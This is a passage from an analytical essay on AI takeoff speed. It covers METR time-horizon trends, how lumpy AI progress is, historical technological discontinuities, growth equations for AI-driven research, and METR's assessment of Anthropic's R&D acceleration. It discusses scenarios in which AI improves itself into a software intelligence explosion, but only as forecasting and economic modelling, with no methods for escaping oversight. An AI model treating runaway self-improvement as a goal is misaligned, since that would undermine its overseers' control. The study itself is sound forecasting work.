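The last row is calculated from the two above it. At the older doubling time of seven months, the passage on METR's tasks would take about eight years. So even the steeper curve is considerably more gradual than a wave that crashes within a year. But pooling strong and weak models tends to flatten a curve, so the passage may be shorter than the table implies.

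Mertens and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the kind of work, since METR's tasks have definite right answers and theirs often don't. A simple difference between software and other occupations can't explain it, because computer and mathematical jobs in their own survey have a slope of 0.29, almost the same as the average. The form of the test seems a likelier cause. A model writes about as much to describe a week-long project in 700 words as it does to answer a ten-minute query. METR's tasks, by contrast, require working software, and every additional step is another chance to fail.

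Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, even for software tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of length. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both gains are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

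In the log-normal model, the flat stretch is a small cluster of tasks that differ greatly in length but turned out to be about equally hard, and models became able to do them at about the same time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in the data should follow a straight line, so tasks that take people weeks or months could produce more flat stretches, or steep ones.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that its older set of tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours, and it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual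 people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is therefore more certain than any single horizon estimate, such as the working week.

### Work that is hard to check

METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, because AI is much better at some kinds of task than at others. Much of the difference seems to depend on how easily someone can check the result. Developers train models by trial and error on problems with automatic checks, such as code that has to pass tests, and this works less well when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

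METR's November update included tasks of the second kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capability.

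These results are hard to express on Hanson's single scale. A model that can finish a week's worth of programming but can't design one useful test can do many tasks that take people longer than the one it fails. Two tasks that a person would find equally hard, and that use the same part of the brain, could therefore become automatable years apart.

AI companies have begun to measure this gap in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's staff use coding agents. The agents finished 46% of the tasks researchers delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) used these data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. His numbers imply that the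 agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's trend, extended to the same models, gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

OpenAI's two figures imply that the log-odds of success fall by about 1.3 for each tenfold increase in task length. This estimate is crude, but it is close to METR's slope and far from the MIT survey's. Real research inside an AI company seems to get harder with length about as quickly as METR's tasks do. The main difference is that a given success rate comes at much shorter lengths, and some of that difference may be spurious. Naam discusses the objections that some delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead of both companies.

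The effect of a gap this size on takeoff depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on messy work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would trail those on benchmarks by a year and a half, which would hardly slow a takeoff. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026, though four months of data from one company are too few to tell whether this will continue. If it does, AI will take over checkable work quickly and leave a long tail of other tasks, much as in Korinek and Suh's bout of automation.

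## Whether AI advances in many small steps or a few large ones

Even if the difficulty of tasks is widely spread, automation is steady only if AI moves up the difficulty scale at a steady rate. Suppose the spread is three orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks, and it gains five orders of magnitude over the next ten years. If the gain comes from hundreds of small advances, the share of tasks AI can do climbs to 80% over the decade. If it all comes from one advance, the share jumps to 80% as soon as someone trains a model that uses it. Hanson calls this second kind of progress lumpy.

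Lumpiness also affects who benefits, because a team that finds a very large advance could get far ahead of its rivals. Hanson doubts that such advances are common. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he gave the example of locomotives. The performance of the best locomotive has risen with some jumps since about 1800, but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total gain.

### The evidence from citations

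Hanson proposed using citations to check whether AI is an exception, since a field that advances in fewer, larger steps should have more unequal citation counts. He had read in *Science of science*, a review by Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues of research on how science works, that citations in most disciplines follow the same log-normal curve, and he expected AI research to follow it too. He would have changed his mind if citations in recent machine learning had been unusually unequal.

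The review took its curve from *Universality of citation distributions*, which examined papers published mainly in 1999. That study's only computer science category was cybernetics, with 704 papers. It therefore provided little evidence that computer science follows the common curve, and that evidence predated modern machine learning.

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested the claim on 184 fields. If one curve fitted them all, about 10% of the papers in each field would be among the top tenth overall. The actual figure ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Much of the discrepancy came from uncited papers, which the original study left out. The fields differed far more when Waltman and colleagues counted only the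 first three years of citations, which makes Hanson's test hard to apply to recent work. Still, the curves are broadly similar. According to *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020), log-normal fits for different fields, journals and institutions have standard deviations of 1 to 1.2 in natural logarithms.

Citations in computer science seem to be more unequal than that. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) reports that the most cited 7% of journal articles received more than half of all citations, compared with about 37% under the common curve. Citations to conference papers were even more unequal. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 if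 a single paper receives them all. The coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. If the distribution is log-normal, that rise would increase the top 1% of papers' share of citations from about 13% to 19%.

Computer science therefore became lumpier by Hanson's own measure as AI came to dominate it. But Lu and colleagues attribute the change to crowding. More than half of the researchers who switched topics moved into AI, and researchers working on the same few ideas will cite the same few papers, regardless of how large the advances in those papers are. The study also has no separate figure for machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that papers using AI had more unequal citations than others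 in every field it examined, with the top 20% of these papers receiving about 80% of the citations. Those papers mostly apply AI to other sciences, so they provide little evidence about the size of advances in AI itself.

Hanson acknowledged that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field instead of how large it is. The best paper of the year would then receive the same multiple of the average citation count whether it transformed the field or barely improved on the previous year's best. Every field would also have the same citation curve, no matter how much the fields differed in lumpiness. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence for it.

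Fortunato and colleagues explain that papers attract citations partly because they already have many, a process that could produce similar inequality in any field. *Universality of citation distributions* mentions that votes for candidates in proportional elections follow a log-normal curve of nearly the same width as the one for citations. Candidates are not research advances, so the common shape may come from the way attention accumulates. Citations are therefore weak evidence about the size of advances, whether they seem to favour many small steps or a few large ones.

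### How lumpy a log-normal curve is

Hanson could also be right that AI follows the common curve and still underestimate how uneven that curve is. If the sizes of advances are log-normal, with a standard deviation of s in natural logarithms, the share of total progress that comes from the largest 1% is

share of the top 1% = Φ(s − 2.33)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations above the middle at which the top 1% begins. For the top 10%, 1.28 replaces 2.33.

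| Standard deviation (s) | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Share of the smaller half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 39% | 16% |
| 1.14 (the citation curve) | 12% | 44% | 13% |
| 2 | 37% | 76% | 2% |

All three distributions are log-normal, but in the last one a few advances account for most of the progress. Fortunato and colleagues add that the most cited papers follow a power law, which has a thicker tail than a log-normal distribution, so the largest advances may be larger than the table implies.

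Whether anyone would notice a jump also depends on how many advances contribute. If AI gains ten orders of magnitude over twenty years, it averages half an order a year. If 1,000 advances contribute and their sizes follow the citation curve, the largest is typically worth about 0.2 orders of magnitude, or five months of average progress. With a standard deviation of 2, the largest is worth about a year and a half. If only 20 advances contribute, the largest is typically worth two orders of magnitude on the citation curve, or four years of average progress. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if many advances contribute and the spread in their sizes is moderate.

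### The sizes of advances in AI software

Researchers can measure some advances directly by how much they reduce the computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements made since 2012. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7.

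The Transformer was the main exception. Its advantage over the LSTM, the earlier standard design, grew with the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reduced the computing needed by a factor of 77 at 2017 computing budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. They put the combined gain from all the improvements they considered at a factor of 3,360 by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of that gain, or 88% together with a better rule for dividing computing between larger models and more data.

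This is much lumpier than the citation curve, and the gain at 2017 budgets was already large. A 77-fold saving is 1.9 orders of magnitude. With a spread of three orders of magnitude, that saving would raise the share of tasks within reach from 16% to 36%. With the narrower spread that corresponds to Davidson's best guess, the share would reach 67%.

The rest of the Transformer's advantage came gradually, as developers built larger models. One large discovery can therefore look like a steady trend for years. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a modern type of Transformer, measured against LSTMs, appears to grow by 63% a year as budgets rise, even without new discoveries. A smooth curve of software progress is poor evidence that the discoveries behind it were small.

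Other estimates of the Transformer's contribution are lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) equates it to a sevenfold gain in computing, about 20% of the progress from software over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same research for a sixtyfold gain, which would be about 40%. Their own experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so their figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation. Their total is also below an earlier estimate of 22,000 times, and many small improvements may explain the difference. Even if they explain all of it, the Transformer would still account for nearly 60% of the gain.

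Progress looks different within a single design. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight graphics processors. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8. The largest step, from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, combined several changes and accounted for 22% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. By early 2026 the record was 96.8 seconds. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system of the same name that cut another 1.6 seconds by making better use of the processors' memory and avoiding repeated calculations.

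The speedrun fits Hanson's picture of many small improvements well, but a contest to refine one small model is unlikely to reveal a replacement for the Transformer. Both kinds of evidence fit if AI software improves in small steps for years between rare, large changes of design. In that case, the small steps since 2017 are weak evidence that the next change of design will also be small.

### Whether one developer can jump ahead

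The Transformer's inventors published it, so it did not give them a lasting monopoly. A company that kept such a discovery secret might do better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for signs of this in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to separate the effects of computing power, shared techniques, and the company that built each model.

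At the frontier, computing explained 80–90% of performance. The best models at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much computing as the best at the start, while shared techniques improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. Companies differed in efficiency, some by a factor of up to 61 from small developers, but this mainly helped them build good small models. A company that wanted the best model needed the most computing, which takes money, chips and time to assemble, so a sudden lead is harder to obtain.

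The method is poorly suited to detecting a secret breakthrough, however, because it gives each company one fixed level of efficiency for the whole period. A discovery halfway through would show up mostly as unexplained variation between that company's models. This variation was large. After the regression had adjusted for company and release date, major developers' models at the 90th percentile still used computing 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Specialisation and fine-tuning may explain much of that range. The results show that no company had needed a secret breakthrough to reach the frontier by early 2025, but they don't rule out that one could put a company there.

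### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, had already settled the matter. He pointed out that it had improved very fast without redesigning itself. If ordinary training could produce such a leap, a sudden takeoff might not require self-improvement. He also complained that Hanson seemed unable to say what would change his mind "short of the world actually ending".

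Hanson compared it to one large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size. He said two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence, and he offered the citation test as another way to prove him wrong. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

People discuss the most striking advances and ignore the rest, so his reply is sound, though limited. On the citation curve, one advance in a thousand is at least 34 times as large as the median. With a standard deviation of 2, it is at least 480 times as large. A very large advance among thousands is therefore unsurprising in either case, but its size would help distinguish the two. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky measured AlphaGo Zero on a scale that allows this comparison.

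Go is also unusually convenient for AI because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. Hanson said that experienced researchers would list such simplifications before concluding that other tasks were close. AlphaGo Zero shows that AI can suddenly surpass people at one task, but a sudden takeoff requires AI to do this at most tasks at once.

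### Small steps with one sudden result

The first nuclear bomb presents a different problem for Hanson. It required many separate advances in physics, chemistry and engineering, none of which made any explosive more powerful on its own. *Lumpiness*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, concludes more generally that small insights do not guarantee gradual progress. Like gears in a machine, they may have little effect until the last one is in place. Counting citations or patents would not reveal such a threshold, because each insight could be of ordinary size.

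Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compares the power of explosives with that of the same weight of TNT. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The atomic bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful. Grace suggests several reasons for the jump. Fission was a newly discovered energy source, far more concentrated than any chemical reaction, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. By the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices building one.

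AI development has so far lacked most of these features. Developers have been spending heavily for years, and weaker models are useful enough to sell, whereas less than a critical mass of fissile material cannot sustain the chain reaction a bomb needs. A threshold remains possible if, as Byrnes believes, present systems lack some essential part of intelligence. The bomb shows that such thresholds exist in nature, but machine learning has no known counterpart to the physics of critical mass.

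Gradual progress can also cause a jump when a technology first becomes good enough for a new use. Early aeroplanes grew faster year by year, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners, so the speed record for crossing the ocean jumped as soon as their range reached some 1,600 miles. Intercontinental missiles were bound to cause an even larger jump, because a missile is unpowered for most of its flight and can cover the distance only if it starts out extremely fast. Grace points out that someone who followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted this jump. Similarly, even if all its skills improve gradually, AI could go from useless to valuable at a job when it masters the last skill the job requires.

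### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in technology to find out how common such jumps are. It measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and counted jumps of at least ten years. It called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

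| Development | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 years |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 years |
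| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | No jump of 10 years |

AI Impacts found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, 39 of which were worth over a century. Many came from trends too unclear to show much, and only 14 of the jumps worth over a century were robust. Those 14 came from ten events and occurred in 32% of the trends. The researchers had looked for technologies likely to have jumped, so they treat the 32% figure as a loose upper bound. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies, or 24%.

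On average, 1.4% of the data points in a trend were large, robust jumps, and they contributed 14% of its progress. Under the citation curve, the largest 1.4% of advances would also account for about 14%. The close match is partly luck, given how AI Impacts chose its trends, but it supports Hanson's view that most progress comes from smaller steps. Most trends had no large, robust jumps, but in those that did, the jumps contributed 38% of all progress. A forecaster who gave AI no chance of such a jump would therefore be overconfident.

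The two AI cases point towards gradual progress, though the evidence on AlexNet is weak because the earlier trend covered only two years. Whether an advance counts as a large jump also depends on the measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, and a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable was therefore an enormous jump for short messages but possibly no progress for long ones.

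### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A dispute about language models centred on the choice of measure. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described "emergent abilities", which appeared in larger models but not in small ones. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models across a wide range of sizes scored close to zero, but scores rose steeply for models above that range. Extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise. If abilities arrive this way, a somewhat larger model might acquire a dangerous one without warning.

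Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they scored the same arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved gradually with model size.

A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

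| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |
| 98.75% | 78% |

The error rate halves steadily from each row to the next, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the model had learned almost nothing until it was right nine times out of ten on each step. Even so, to go from 10% to 90% success on a long task, a model has to cut its error rate per step about 22-fold, which takes four and a half halvings. If errors halve every six months, that is more than two years. A model that makes this jump between two releases a few months apart has probably improved unusually fast, and the scoring can't be the whole explanation.

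A sudden change on one score is still real even if another score rises smoothly. A program that must run without errors may be worthless until every part works, so the right-hand column matters more to its users. There are also so many possible measures that it is easy to find a smooth one after the fact. A smooth measure gives useful warning only if people are tracking it beforehand and know roughly what level the task requires, as they could have done with rockets.

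## Whether AI speeds up its own development

Many small advances can also produce a fast takeoff if each one makes the next quicker to find. AI companies already use AI to write software and run experiments. Their progress will keep accelerating only if the help they get from AI grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation describe this race with an equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving the software. Then

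growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here k is a constant, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth. λ is usually lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half as much growth once software is four times as efficient.

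With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate of A falls as A rises. If research effort R grows exponentially, it can make up for problems getting harder, and A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of R.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on those chips, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to

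A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if the ratio is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour has a share α in research effort and computing has the rest, then

R = labour^α · computing^(1−α)

If computing is fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(αλ−β), and progress accelerates only if αλ/β is above 1. When labour and computing matter equally, α is 0.5 and λ/β must be above 2.

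### Fizzle or explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the hardware can run only one researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The hardware can then run two researchers, and after another doubling, four. Whether the doublings come faster depends on how many papers each one requires.

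| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, so progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for the next doubling grows less than twofold. If that number triples each time, progress slows down. If it grows by half, the doublings come faster and faster, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Returns diminish in both cases, since every doubling takes more papers than the last.

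Eth and Davidson measure returns with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. This corresponds to λ/β in the growth equation. They estimated r from past research by people, comparing the speed of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. Between 2012 and 2017, the computing needed to run leading image-recognition programs fell 18-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. For AI software in general, they think efficiency doubles about twice a year, or four times a year if gains in ability are included. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1.

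That estimate depends on what counts as research effort. A count of researchers leaves out the computing power they use for experiments, which also grew greatly each year. Suppose that the number of researchers doubles every two years, that experimental computing doubles twice a year, and that labour and computing matter equally. Research effort then doubles 1.25 times a year. If software doubles twice a year, λ/β is 1.6 and α·λ/β is 0.8, so progress would fizzle on fixed hardware. If software doubles four times a year, α·λ/β is 1.6 and progress would explode. The answer therefore depends on how one measures software progress, which Eth and Davidson call "really hard to measure".

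Software progress could still be fast in a fizzle. If software doubles in the first month after full automation and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r stayed at 3, software would become infinitely good in under three months, so r would have to fall, ultimately because of physical limits. Eth and Davidson don't know how much AI could improve before r fell.

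### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The growth equation may understate how much experiments depend on computing power, because it lets enough labour make up for any shortage of computing. Davidson's earlier model of the economy used a formula in which one input can only partly replace another, with ρ set to −0.5. Applied to labour and computing with the same ρ, this formula caps what extra labour can do when computing is fixed. In the table, labour and computing have equal weight.

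| Increase in research labour | Research effort if labour can always substitute | Research effort if it can do so only partly | Research effort under a strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | no change |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times | no change |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 3.8 times | no change |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 4 times | no change |

With partial substitution, a tenfold increase in labour still more than doubles research effort. After that, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would not double it again. Progress could therefore speed up noticeably for a while and then slow down, because research effort would stop growing while the problems kept getting harder.

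Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If an experiment that used to occupy a hundred chips needs only ten, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments. Computing for experiments then effectively grows along with A, and the condition moves back towards λ/β > 1. They make a similar argument about training runs, which take months and would otherwise limit how quickly one generation of AI could produce the next.

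Cheaper experiments help less if researchers must test ideas on the largest models. The Transformer's advantage over earlier designs, for instance, grew with model size, so small experiments would have understated it. If many important discoveries are like that, developers can't find them without more hardware.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that full automation of AI research isn't enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", though people often assume it is. The term means an acceleration that continues without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. According to the equation, progress could slow down even if AI did every research task, if α·λ/β were below 1.

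### Diminishing returns in other fields

In *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, the writer Brian Chau rejects the idea of runaway self-improvement. He argues that useful discoveries have eventually become harder to find in every field of research. Many fields produce tools that speed up their own work, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, and companies invest their earnings in improving themselves, but none has grown without limit. Chau concludes that the chance of runaway self-improvement is far below 0.01%, and he calls the opposite view "AI monotheism" because it makes AI an exception to a general rule. He also quotes Hanson's log-normal model in support.

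Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion, since Eth and Davidson's example assumes them and still produces one. AI differs from other fields because the technology itself could supply research effort. A better microscope helps biologists, but it doesn't add to their number or do their thinking, so research effort in biology doesn't rise in proportion to microscope quality. Chau and Hanson both compare AI to companies, which is a closer analogy, but a company has to find and train each new employee.

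The historical record also can't support a probability as low as Hanson's 0.01%. If something has never happened in n independent cases, the usual statistical upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, so a bound of 0.01% would require 30,000 independent fields of research without a single case. Hanson's model doesn't provide that evidence either, because it assumes steady exponential growth in computing, and the dispute is over whether AI changes that growth rate.

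Some of Chau's factual premises are out of date. He wrote that the best AI programs struggled to automate "menial cosmetic software changes". According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its model Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* supports this caution, reporting that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. Even so, Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents more than double what an Anthropic researcher can do.

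Chau also saw no evidence that AI was anywhere near directing its own research. That premise has held up better, though by late 2026 AI could attempt a whole research project. He advised readers to trust future evidence over any model, including his own. The most important evidence since then comes from inside Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mainly to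 analyse the data. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

Most of the team settled on a pace twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. This figure applies to "well-specified tasks", where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast instead.

#### The index

The evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

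METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so this estimate could include models that the company never released. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. The internal models also make a lasting change in the trend more plausible, because from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace.

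The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The log-normal model has a similar problem, because one can't separate the rate of progress from the spread of difficulty by looking at the pace of automation alone. Anthropic's scores are also approaching the maximum on more of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

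METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own index indicates, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

#### The share due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its guess of 80% for AI's share applies only to October 2026, and it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but tried far more ideas with AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

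The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of comments. Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from training models at scale to reason through problems by trial and error. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this training. Nobody credited that acceleration to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in late 2025. If AI assistance had added to the gains from the new training method, the leading edge of the whole field should have sped up twice, but it did not.

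This explanation fits the lower figure for all developers and METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI was the main cause by October 2026. METR based that judgement on the index and on internal evidence whose strength outsiders can't check.

#### The redactions

Anthropic redacted key evidence, including estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company had the right to remove any non-public information and wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

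Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. These details are some reason for caution, but no clear reason to think METR's estimate is too high. METR noted that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions, which could also have led it to be too gentle.

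In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

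### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps how much AI must be helping each researcher, and reaches a figure of about ten.

Cotra begins with effective compute, which grows through better software and larger training runs. METR found no faster growth in training compute, so software must account for the whole acceleration. If software used to contribute half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If it contributed two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times, because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not be the only cause.

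She next considers experiments, giving labour and computing equal weight, so α is 0.5 and research effort grows with the square root of labour. Labour therefore has to increase four to nine times for software to improve two to three times as fast without more computing.

Cotra then accounts for problems getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes a growing amount of labour. She guesses that after several months of faster progress, the necessary increase in labour has reached about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Having ten times as many employees would be less useful than this, because they would have to coordinate their work.

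The result is very sensitive to its inputs. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the first two steps would require only 2.1 to 2.6 times as much labour. At a factor of 3, they would require 16 to 25 times as much. With METR's central estimate and a labour weight (α) of 0.7, they would require about four or five times as much instead of six to nine.

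Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. People may remember the tasks that AI sped up most, and an experiment that takes minutes to set up can still wait days for a training run. The two figures could easily agree by coincidence.

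If Cotra is right, AI went from helping researchers modestly to multiplying their labour tenfold in a year or two, which suggests that its contribution could grow quickly again. But it would also mean that ten times the labour only doubled the rate of progress, so scarce computing and harder problems must already be offsetting most of the gain. Cotra emphasizes how quickly AI's contribution grew, and notes that naively extrapolating the compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

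Davidson (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion in *Updates from METR report*, a LessWrong post that separates two predictions people tend to conflate. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon do all AI research, but he regards METR's findings as only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

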